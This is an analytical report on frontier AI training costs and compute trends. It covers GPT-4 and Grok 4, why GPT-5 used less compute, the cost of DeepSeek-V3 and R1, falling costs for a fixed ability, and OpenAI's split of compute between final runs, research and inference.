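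The costs of GPT-4 and Grok 4, which came out 28 months apart, are not enough to tell whether the cost of record runs grew 2.4× a year or doubled every eight months. Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, the slower rate gives about $310 million for a record run at Grok 4's release, and the faster rate gives $450 million. Grok 4's estimated cost of $490 million is closer to the second figure. However, GPT-4's amortized cost may have been around $55 million, if A100s lost value as slowly as their 2022 price suggests, and then even the slower rate gives $420 million. At cloud prices, the increase from GPT-4 to Grok 4 is only sixfold, or 2.2× a year.

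### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Training computation has grown faster than its cost. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about 5× a year since 2020 (90% interval 4× to 6×). It also puts the growth in computing per dollar at about 1.35× a year. Dividing the first rate by the second suggests that the cost of a run should grow 3.7× a year.

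An example shows how the pieces combine. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 chips for 70 days. A year later it trains the next one on 40,000 chips for 98 days, and each new chip does 1.8 times as much arithmetic per hour as an old one:

2 (more chips) × 1.4 (longer run) × 1.8 (faster chips) ≈ 5

These factors are close to the actual ones. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models grew 1.4× a year after 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest when published. The power required for frontier training doubles every year, according to Epoch AI, while the power per chip rises only a few percent, so the number of chips must nearly double each year. The factor of 1.8 accounts for the remaining growth.

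The developer uses 2.8 times as many chip-hours. The new chips do 1.8 times as much computing per hour and 35% more per dollar, so a chip-hour costs a third more (1.8 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 1.33). The total cost again rises 3.7-fold (2.8 × 1.33).

This is well above the measured 2.4×, probably for three reasons. The cost series starts in 2015 and includes the slow years before GPT-3, while the compute series starts in 2020. The cost series also includes Google's cheap TPUs. Finally, some of the speed-up comes from representing numbers with fewer digits, which lets the same chip do more operations. Epoch AI attributes an eightfold improvement over ten years, or about 23% a year, to lower precision. The depreciation rate that Cottier and colleagues used leaves this improvement out. If the 1.35× does too, the expected growth in cost falls to 3.0× a year, the same as the measured rate without TPUs, though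 the intervals are so wide that the match is partly luck.

Longer runs let a developer use more computation without buying a bigger cluster. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018 to longer runs. At more recent rates, the share is about a fifth on a logarithmic scale, because run length grows by a factor of 1.4 while training computation grows by a factor of 5. Longer runs should also make the cost of a run grow faster than the cost of the cluster. Cottier and colleagues expected acquisition costs to rise about 2× a year but measured 2.5×, and they attribute the difference to the different models in each calculation.

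Training Grok 4 took about 24 times as much computation as training GPT-4 but only 4.5 times as many chip-hours, so each chip-hour delivered more than five times as much computation. The H100's higher peak speed accounts for a factor of 3.2. The remaining factor of 1.7 would have to come from better utilization or lower precision, and it would be smaller if Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4's chip-hours is too low.

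### Why runs beyond nine months do not pay

Developers cannot keep lengthening their training runs forever. A run uses the chips and training methods available when it starts, and both improve quickly. A competitor who starts later can use better ones and finish on the same day with a better model.

Epoch AI estimated the best length under the assumption that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, and that hardware price-performance improves 1.35× a year. Together, these make each dollar about 4.05 times as effective after a year's wait. For a run of *T* years that has to end on a fixed date, the useful computation per dollar of cluster is proportional to:

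*T* ÷ 4.05^*T*

A longer run raises both the numerator, because the cluster has more time to work, and the denominator, because an earlier start means older technology. The ratio is highest when *T* = 1 ÷ ln 4.05, which is 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. This is Epoch AI's median estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is soft. By the formula, a year-long run is only 6% worse than the best choice. An 18-month run is 30% worse, about as bad as stopping after three months. Extending a run by a month or two therefore does very little harm by this measure, though the developer may lose customers during the delay.

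The result also depends strongly on the pace of algorithmic progress, for which Epoch AI gives a range of 2× to 6× a year. The best run length is about a year at 2× and less than six months at 6×. So if progress speeds up, runs should get shorter, even though developers have more computing power.

The weakest assumption is that a run cannot benefit from progress made after it starts. Epoch AI thinks engineers can add newly bought chips to a cluster partway through a run, so it left growing budgets out of its main calculation. Developers can also change the training data midway or apply new post-training methods at the end, which makes a long pre-training run less wasteful than the formula implies. But changing the model's basic design usually means starting again.

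Epoch AI expected training times to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Once training runs stop getting longer, computation grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, unless developers add chips faster or spread a run over several sites, either of which would require more expensive clusters.

### Whether the trend still holds

In September 2026, 14 months after Grok 4's release, Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run. If the record had kept growing fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP by then. At 2.4× growth a year, the cost of the largest run would have reached about $1.4 billion. Developers may have done larger runs without disclosing them, so the lack of a new record is only weak evidence that growth has stopped. Stronger evidence suggests that the most capable models no longer need record runs.

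The clearest break in the trend came with GPT-5, which probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released by OpenAI six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Each previous whole-numbered GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training alone to continue the pattern. That would have cost $1.4 billion on H100s at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour.

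Epoch AI's explanation is that reinforcement learning had become a much better use of money. New methods for training reasoning models, which appeared in late 2024, let developers cut pre-training roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's example, a model costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. The new methods could match it with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. The figures are rough, and the saving varies between tasks.

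OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time, according to Epoch AI. Larger models take longer to run through the practice tasks used in reinforcement learning, and experiments on them cost more. Anthropic's models had also been beating OpenAI's at coding, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI probably thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

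Scores published in December 2026 support the claim that the size of the pre-training run no longer predicted capability well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on Kaplan's article, compares OpenAI's models by pre-training loss (their error in predicting text, so lower is better) and by a combined score on many tests. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and a score of 137. The reasoning model o3 had a worse loss, 0.902, but a higher score, 149.

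The cost of training the best models may therefore have risen very little for a while. Epoch AI found that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, used less than three times GPT-4's computation. Three times GPT-4's FLOP would cost about $90 million at the H100 prices above, while GPT-4 itself cost $78 million at the cloud prices of its day. Over the same period, the record for any model rose more than sixfold. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more computation than most of these leading models but did not clearly outperform the best of them.

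Epoch AI thought this would be temporary. Post-training computation had been growing so quickly, by one estimate tenfold every four months, that it would soon match pre-training computation. Further growth would then raise the cost of the whole run. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more computation than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

Kaplan's statement in December 2026 is evidence that the pause lasted longer, at least at Anthropic. Like McCandlish, Kaplan said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that were the most capable in the world. A run of that size costs up to about $140 million at 40% utilization, and twice that if heavy reinforcement learning halves utilization. According to 机器之心, Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, and thought that a developer might be able to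 stay at the frontier without any run exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP.

The word "most" allows exceptions, and those could be the models that would set a cost record. In a reply to backslashN's post, the LessWrong user Vladimir Nesov pointed out that the statement is compatible with larger runs for Anthropic's biggest models, Mythos and Fable. Nesov guessed that Fable 5 used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would cost about $420 million on the same assumptions. Nesov had also guessed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the smaller Opus 4 models, but lowered that estimate after Anthropic's disclosure.

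It is also unclear how far Anthropic's experience applies to other companies. IT之家 reports that McCandlish believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its competitors do, but acknowledges that Anthropic cannot see their data. The FLOP count for one model can also leave out computation that the model depends on. If a developer uses a large model to write training data for a smaller one, the smaller model's count looks low only because it excludes the large model's training. Epoch AI calls this an open problem in measuring training computation. Anthropic has not said how much it affects Claude.

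OpenAI's latest models might have revived the old trend. According to 机器之心, an analysis by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, found that OpenAI's pre-training loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than before. Larger runs could explain that, but so could better data or algorithms. Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, even though most of its models that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

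Some of the delay is now deliberate. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment.

Amodei had expected much faster growth. In an April 2024 podcast interview, which Cottier and colleagues cite, he said that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single training run that year, and up to $10 billion within the next two years. No known training run for a model released by the end of 2025 cost even $1 billion. Grok 4 cost about half that, and Epoch AI thought GPT-4.5 had cost slightly less than Grok 4.

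Amodei may have had a broader cost in mind. If final runs account for 10–23% of development compute, as Denain and Wu estimated for three other developers, a $490 million run would imply roughly $2 billion to $5 billion of development compute. A claim that a new model costs several billion dollars could therefore be right for the whole research program but overstate the cost of the final run by a factor of ten. Research budgets can also keep growing while the largest run stays the same size. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that company-wide spending on computing is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× at OpenAI.

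## DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek is an AI company in Hangzhou that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer spun off in 2023. In December 2024 it released V3, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its parameters. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes V3 as comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and puts its training cost at $5.576 million.

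The $5.6 million figure is the cost of the final training run at cloud prices, assuming each of DeepSeek's H800 chips rents for $2 an hour. Nvidia made the H800 to comply with American export controls. It computes as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Training on longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
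| Post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

Pre-training covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took about 54 days on 2,048 chips. DeepSeek never had to return to an earlier checkpoint, so the $5.6 million figure includes no repeated work. The figure assumes that each chip was rented for $2 an hour, although DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centers. At $1.50 an hour the total would be $4.2 million, and at $3 it would be $8.4 million.

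DeepSeek did not present the $5.6 million as the cost of developing V3. Right after giving the figure, it said that this excluded "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a model to find out what that part contributes.) The figure also leaves out salaries and the training of another model. V3 learned some of its reasoning from one of DeepSeek's R1 models, and 5,000 chip-hours would have been far too few to train that model as well.

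Some readers suspected that DeepSeek had understated the chip-hours. Epoch AI checked the reported figure against the size of the model and found no evidence of this. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token, so the usual rule of six FLOP per parameter per token gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the reported number of training tokens. Doing that much computation in the reported chip-hours implies a utilization of 23%, which is already low for a large run, and any hidden chip-hours would make it lower still. The number of training tokens is harder to check than the model's size, which outsiders can measure by downloading the model.

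### Why the run was cheap

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about one-eighteenth of them for any one token. Most of them are in small sub-networks called experts, a design known as a sparse mixture of experts. In most layers, each token goes to one expert that always runs and to eight of 256 others. A conventional model of the same total size would have needed about 18 times as much computation to train on the same text, but it would probably also have been better, so the real saving is smaller.

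DeepSeek also did most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. In theory this doubles the chips' speed, so without it training could have cost as much as $11 million.

The drawback of a mixture of experts is that the experts sit on different chips, which have to exchange data constantly. Epoch AI calculated that this traffic alone could have taken longer than the whole training run did if the chips had stopped computing to exchange data. DeepSeek's engineers had the chips exchange most of the data while computing, but utilization still reached only 23%.

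None of the basic ideas was new. Google had used a mixture of experts for translation in 2020, and *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) cites this as a reason not to call V3's design a sudden breakthrough. Leading American laboratories had already been training with 8-bit numbers for some time, according to the SemiAnalysis article *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). DeepSeek's achievement was to make these methods work together at a large scale and to publish how it did so.

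### The reaction in January 2025

V3 attracted little attention outside the industry. On January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3 that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on standard tests. DeepSeek had not published a cost for R1, so journalists and investors used the $5.6 million figure for V3. A week later, Nvidia lost about 17% of its value in one day, a record $600 billion.

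The $5.6 million figure is the rent for a single training run and isn't comparable to the entire budgets of American companies. That comparison underlies the worry, summed up by TechSpot, that if a startup could build such a model without billions of dollars' worth of chips, others could too. Analysts at Bank of America called the figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, although DeepSeek had stated those exclusions itself.

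R1's low price probably added to the confusion. DeepSeek charged $2.20 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1. Epoch AI attributed most of this gap to OpenAI's profit margin, so the gap was weak evidence of what either model cost to train.

### What DeepSeek owned and what its rivals paid

Patel and colleagues estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, which it shared with High-Flyer. About 10,000 were H800s and 10,000 were H100s, and many of the rest were H20s, a weaker chip for the Chinese market. They put the total cost of buying the servers at about $1.6 billion and the cost of operating them at another $944 million, presumably over several years. They were more confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history.

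TechSpot made the opposite mistake when it reported the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" behind the model. Most of those chips weren't used in V3's final run, and DeepSeek still owned them afterwards. At $1.6 billion for 50,000 chips, the 2,048 that trained V3 would have cost about $65 million. At the depreciation rate Cottier and colleagues used, those 2,048 chips lost roughly $3 million in value during pre-training. So V3's amortized cost was probably a little over half its cost at cloud prices, much as it was for GPT-4.

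The comparison also overstated American training costs. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the end of January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the idea that DeepSeek had done for $6 million what cost American companies billions. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost "a few $10M's" to train, and that Anthropic had trained it 9 to 12 months earlier.

Amodei argued that V3 was no cheaper than the trend predicted. He estimated that the cost of a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year, and that V3 was somewhat worse than the American models, by an amount equivalent to perhaps half the training budget. Together, these would make it normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An eighth of Sonnet's cost is $5.6 million if Sonnet cost $45 million. If Sonnet cost $30 million, an eighth is $3.75 million, and V3 was more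 expensive than the trend predicted.

Amodei runs a competitor and was writing to defend export controls on chips, so the claim that V3 was worth only half of Sonnet deserves some suspicion. But Epoch AI similarly concluded that DeepSeek was about six months behind the leading American laboratories in computing efficiency.

### The $294,000 for R1

In September 2025, DeepSeek published an updated version of its R1 paper in *Nature*, with the cost of training V3 into a reasoning model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a total of 147,000 H800-hours, or $294,000 at the same rate of $2 an hour. Of this, $202,000 went to R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. Generating example answers cost $10,000, and training R1 itself cost $82,000.

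R1 is built on V3, so its $294,000 training cost comes on top of the roughly $6 million for the base model, as Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* points out. The two disclosed figures add up to $5.87 million. That total excludes the cost of DeepSeek's trial of the method on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used older A100 chips. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water* treated the $294,000 as the price of a flagship model and compared it with Amodei's 2024 projection that a new model might come to cost more than $100 billion.

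The disclosure showed that 512 chips had trained R1 in less than two weeks. This undercut the suspicion of Patel and colleagues that DeepSeek had kept quiet about R1's computation because the amount would reveal how many chips it had. Epoch AI's estimate of about $1 million was closer but still more than three times too high. It assumed that training used 1,024 questions at a time, with 64 attempts at each. That would have taken 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP for R1-Zero alone, more than the chips could have done in the reported time even at the peak speed Epoch AI assumed for them.

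| Figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $294,000 | R1's reasoning stage, at rental prices | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| $5.576 million | V3's final run, at rental prices | Disclosed by DeepSeek |
| "a few $10M's" | Training of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, price basis unstated | Disclosed by Amodei |
| Over $500 million | DeepSeek's hardware spending up to January 2025 | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |
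| $1.6 billion | Servers available to DeepSeek and High-Flyer | Estimate by Patel and colleagues |

If DeepSeek trained on answers from OpenAI's models, as OpenAI researchers reportedly believed, it benefited from training that OpenAI had paid for, and none of these figures include that cost. DeepSeek told the *Nature* reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, but acknowledged that V3's training text came from the web and would have included some AI-generated writing. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not rule out copying but thought that, given other laboratories' replications, it was not needed to explain R1's results.

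### The falling cost of a fixed ability

DeepSeek-V3 was mainly an example of how the cost of training a model as good as last year's best falls, because researchers find better methods and chips get cheaper. Investors treated it as a break in a different trend, the long-run rise in the cost of training the most capable model of the day.

The computation needed to train a model to a given level of performance was falling long before DeepSeek. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less computation in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months.

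*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the computation a language model needs to reach a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The paper first combines 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 tests, into a single scale of ability. It then estimates how much ability rises with computation alone, using three generations of Meta's Llama models because the models within each generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. On average, ability rose by 0.168 points each time computation grew by a factor of *e* (about 2.7).

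Finally, they subtracted the effect of computation from the progress of the best models. What remained, 0.297 points a year, they credited to better methods. The yearly saving is then:

exp(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate ranges from 1× (no progress) to 50×. Most of the uncertainty comes from the 0.168, which is based on only 12 models. Using Llama 2 alone gives a saving of 4× a year, and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20×. When Ho and colleagues tracked the most efficient models instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9×.

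Suppose, then, that a final training run costs $100 million today. Two years later, a run that produces an equally capable model would cost:

| Yearly saving in computation | Computing at today's prices | Computing 1.35× cheaper each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1× (lowest estimate) | $100 million | $55 million |
| 4× (Llama 2) | $6.3 million | $3.4 million |
| 6× (central estimate) | $2.8 million | $1.5 million |
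| 20× (Llama 3.1) | $250,000 | $140,000 |
| 50× (highest estimate) | $40,000 | $22,000 |

The last rows are hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result themselves. V3 allows a rough check on the central estimate. GPT-4's final run cost about $78 million at cloud prices, about two and a half years before V3's. If V3 was as good as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then on Ho and colleagues' scale a model only as good as GPT-4 would have needed between a ninth and a third of V3's computation, which would have cost roughly $0.6 million to $1.6 million. That is a fall of five to seven times a year, including the effect of cheaper hardware, compared with the eight times a year implied by the central estimate.

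These costs cover only the final run, which usually uses 10–23% of development compute. At that share, a developer that had to find the better methods itself would spend $12 million to $28 million to develop the $2.8 million model.

### The price of use

The price of using a model has fallen even faster on some measures. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), an Epoch AI report, found that the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill has dropped 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. It tracked the cheapest model that reached the score at each date. In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 cost an average of 30 cents per question to score 75% on a hard science exam, and within 18 months a far cheaper model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did equally well.

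This rate cannot be used to estimate how fast training costs fall. A developer can train a small model for longer than usual, which makes it cheaper to run but not cheaper to train. Prices also fall when competition cuts profit margins. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls 5 to 10× a year, and attributes only about 3× to better algorithms.

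Other methods give much slower declines. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the posted prices of 3,208 models and found that quality-adjusted prices only halved each year over 2025 and 2026. Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach a given score, while Zhu tracks prices across the market, including models that few careful buyers would choose. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell. A customer who always buys the newest model may therefore see no savings.

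### Whether efficiency lowers total spending

The investors who sold Nvidia shares assumed that the industry would buy fewer chips if each model needed fewer. That would follow if developers stopped once their models reached a fixed level of ability.

Amodei argued that companies keep spending at least as much on training when it becomes more efficient. In his illustration, a $10 million model solves 40% of a set of coding tasks and a $100 million model solves 60%. A discovery that doubles efficiency cuts the cost of the second model to $50 million, but a company that was willing to pay $100 million will still pay it and get a better model. If better models are valuable enough, it will spend even more, because each dollar now buys more. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a related argument about customers in a February 2025 essay quoted by Willison (2025), writing that the cost of using a given level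 of AI falls about tenfold a year and that lower prices lead to "much more use".

Economists call this the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in the 19th century that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's consumption of coal. But when the price of an answer falls tenfold, spending on answers rises only if people buy more than ten times as many or move to more expensive models. Patel and colleagues thought the paradox was also "overhyped", but closer to the truth than the fear of too many chips, and they noted that the price of H100s was already rising.

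Efficiency could also discourage spending on training in particular. If a competitor can match a $100 million model for $2.8 million two years later, the original developer has only a short time to earn its money back. This argument is strongest for a company whose customers don't need the best model available.

Total spending has grown sharply since then. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The investors' prediction was wrong, although spending might have grown this much even without gains in efficiency.

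In his January 2025 essay, Amodei predicted that developers would use DeepSeek's methods to train "multi-billion dollar models". Total spending has risen as he expected, but no known final training run has reached that scale so far, so most of the extra money has probably gone to experiments and to serving users.

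## How OpenAI divides its computing between final runs, research and users

Outsiders know more about how OpenAI divides its computing than about how any other leading developer does. Epoch AI estimated that the company spent roughly $7 billion on rented computing in 2024, with about $5 billion going to development and $1.8 billion to inference for users. The final training runs of the models it released, including GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and a preview of o3, cost about $500 million, a tenth of the development spending.

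### How Epoch AI arrived at a tenth

The investor documents behind the company totals list $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed this meant two years, which would mean OpenAI incurred $2 billion in research computing costs in 2024. It added this to the $3 billion for training because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates the two.

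The two-year guess makes little difference to the final runs' share of development compute, which is 12.5% if OpenAI incurred only $1 billion and 8% if it incurred $3 billion. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports that OpenAI's audited accounts show $7.81 billion of research and development expenses for 2024, including staff. Even if all of that had been spent on computing, the final runs would have taken 6%, which is a firmer lower limit.

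Companies release models some months after training them, so Epoch AI counted models released from April 2024 through March 2025 toward 2024. This choice matters a great deal because it includes GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025 but probably trained from May to September 2024.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP count, so it estimated the cost by multiplying the number of chips, the days of training and the rental price. For the other models, it assumed a range of FLOP counts. The last column below shows what those ranges would cost at cloud prices, assuming 40% utilization and $2 per H100-hour.

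| Model | Epoch AI's 10th to 90th percentile | Cost of the final run |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 40,000–100,000 H100s, 90–165 days, $1.50–$3 an hour | $200–750 million |
| GPT-4o | 1–5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | $14–70 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 10²⁴–10²⁵ FLOP | $1.4–14 million |
| Sora Turbo, a video model | 10²⁴–10²⁶ FLOP | $1.4–140 million |
| Reasoning models (o1, o3-mini and others) | 1–30% of the computation of their base models | $0.2–25 million |
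| Other models, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1–100% of GPT-4o's computation | $0.1–70 million |

The range for GPT-4.5 assumes that errors in its three inputs are independent. Its midpoint is about $390 million, so GPT-4.5 accounts for most of the $500 million. If the window had closed in December 2024, it would have excluded GPT-4.5, and the share of final runs would have been perhaps 2%. For a company that does one very large run every year or two, the share in any single year depends heavily on when that run happens.

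The table's cost estimate for reasoning models is probably too low, since reinforcement learning keeps chips less busy than pre-training does. If utilization were a quarter of the assumed level, the upper end of the estimate would be $100 million.

The finding that final runs account for a minority of development compute is much firmer than the 10% figure. Even with every input in the table at its high value, the final runs cost about $1.5 billion, or 30% of spending on development compute. Denain and Wu's estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai also support the finding.

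### What the other nine-tenths buys

Epoch AI calculated the remaining $4.5 billion by subtraction, so nobody outside OpenAI can say how much went to each use. It probably went to scaling experiments, synthetic data, basic research, and models that failed or that OpenAI chose not to release. Some may also have gone to models that weren't ready by March 2025.

Scaling experiments, which test an idea on larger and larger models, can use up a budget quickly. An idea that helps a small model may not help a large one, so the last tests have to be fairly big. A test with a tenth of GPT-4.5's computation would cost about $39 million. The $4.5 billion would pay for 115 such tests, or more than a thousand with a hundredth of GPT-4.5's computation.

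The $4.5 billion also buys less computation per dollar than the $500 million spent on final runs. Engineers tune a final run to keep its chips busy for months, while experiments leave chips idle between jobs, during debugging and after crashes. If experiments achieve half the utilization of final runs, the $500 million buys as much computation as $1 billion spent on experiments, and final runs make up 18% of OpenAI's FLOP for development instead of 10%.

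### Spending and capacity from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have disclosed its total computing capacity over several years, which it reported as the electrical power of the data centers it rents. Epoch AI converted the power figures into H100-equivalents using the specifications of Nvidia's main AI chips and servers and an assumed mix of chip generations for each year.

| Year | Development compute | Inference for users | All computing | Capacity at year-end |
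|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | 0.2 gigawatts, 103,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | $7 billion | 0.6 gigawatts, 386,000 H100-equivalents |
| 2025 | $7–11 billion | $6–9 billion | $16 billion | 1.9 gigawatts, 1.7 million H100-equivalents |
| 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | $50 billion (forecast) | 5–6 gigawatts (forecast) |

Only the power figures up to 2025 and the $50 billion forecast come directly from OpenAI. The rest are estimates or figures from press reports and leaked accounts. For the end of 2025, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million H100-equivalents.

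Power tripled each year, but computing capacity roughly quadrupled because newer chips do more work per watt. The power needed for one H100-equivalent fell from about 1.9 kilowatts at the end of 2023 to 1.1 at the end of 2025.

The spending and capacity figures can be checked against each other. If capacity grew steadily through 2025, OpenAI had about 7.9 billion H100-equivalent hours available that year, so spending of $16 billion comes to $2 an hour, the usual market rate. The same calculation for 2024 gives about $3.60, which is high for H100s but reasonable for a fleet that still contained many A100s. At the $1.42 per A100-hour implied for GPT-4, an H100-equivalent hour on A100s costs $4.50.

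Final runs took a larger share of computation than of money partly because GPT-4.5 trained on H100s, which gave OpenAI more computing per dollar than its average chip. At $2 an hour, $500 million buys 250 million H100-hours, or about 18% of OpenAI's development capacity in 2024. If experiments also ran at half the utilization of final runs, final runs accounted for around 30% of the FLOP. These figures are rough, but final runs are a minority in all of them.

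### How the division changed in 2025

Development took almost three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024. For 2025, Epoch AI describes the division between development and inference as roughly even.

Press reports suggest that about 45% of OpenAI's spending on cloud computing in 2025 went to development. *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) starts from OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $13.1 billion and a reported gross margin of 33%, meaning that a third of revenue remained after the cost of running the models. This implies that inference cost about $8.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing that year, which leaves $7.2 billion for development.

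The audited accounts suggest a larger share for development. According to Zitron, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025. It paid another $6.05 billion under "cost of revenue", the expense of delivering its products, and $527 million under sales and marketing, which may include computing for free users. If all of these payments were for computing, 62% of the money went to research and development.

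The payments to Microsoft in OpenAI's accounts probably weren't all for computing, because together they exceed the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent with all its cloud providers. One likely explanation is that they include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, which Sevilla and colleagues put at about 20%, or $2.6 billion in 2025. If that sum is counted under cost of revenue, OpenAI spent less with Microsoft on inference than the accounts seem to show, and development took an even larger share of the spending. A roughly even split between development and users is possible, but the accounts are better evidence, and they suggest that OpenAI spent more on development.

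Either way, inference grew faster than development compute, which rose by between 40% and 110% from 2024 to 2025. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast*, inference costs quadrupled, partly because demand exceeded OpenAI's expectations and the company had to buy expensive capacity at short notice.

None of these figures include the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in Microsoft products. Epoch AI thinks including it might add 25% to OpenAI's total computing, and 50% at most. If OpenAI splits its own computing evenly between development and serving users, an extra 25% would reduce development's share from 50% to 40%. Whether to count Microsoft's computing is debatable, since OpenAI receives some of the revenue but doesn't control the chips.

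### The $50 billion budget for 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that it expected to spend $50 billion on computing that year. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says* (2026) reports that it spent roughly $30 million in 2017. Spending grew by an average of 2.3× a year over that period, but tripled between 2025 and 2026. Part of the latest increase reflects higher prices, since chip rental prices had risen about 30% by May.

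The final bill may be even higher, because OpenAI's spending accelerated sharply in the second half of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

Brockman did not say how OpenAI would divide the $50 billion. If half goes to development, final runs would have to cost $2.5 billion in total to keep their 10% share. OpenAI could spend that much by training several large models in a year, but no known run has cost $1 billion, so the share of final runs has more likely fallen.

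OpenAI's longer-term plans have also grown. In February 2026, it told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion of computing through 2030. A July presentation put computing and infrastructure for 2026 to 2030 at $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. Stan warns that the July category may be broader than February's, so some of the increase may not be real.

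The Decoder also reports that OpenAI projects nearly $440 billion in training costs by 2030, presumably a cumulative total. If that figure is part of the same plan as the $600 billion, training would take almost three-quarters of the budget, as development did in 2024. In that case, OpenAI would be treating the 2025 surge in inference as temporary.

### How a developer should divide its computing

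A chip can serve customers today or help develop a model that will attract more customers later. A developer that wants to make money should move chips from one use to the other until an extra dollar of computing earns the same in both.

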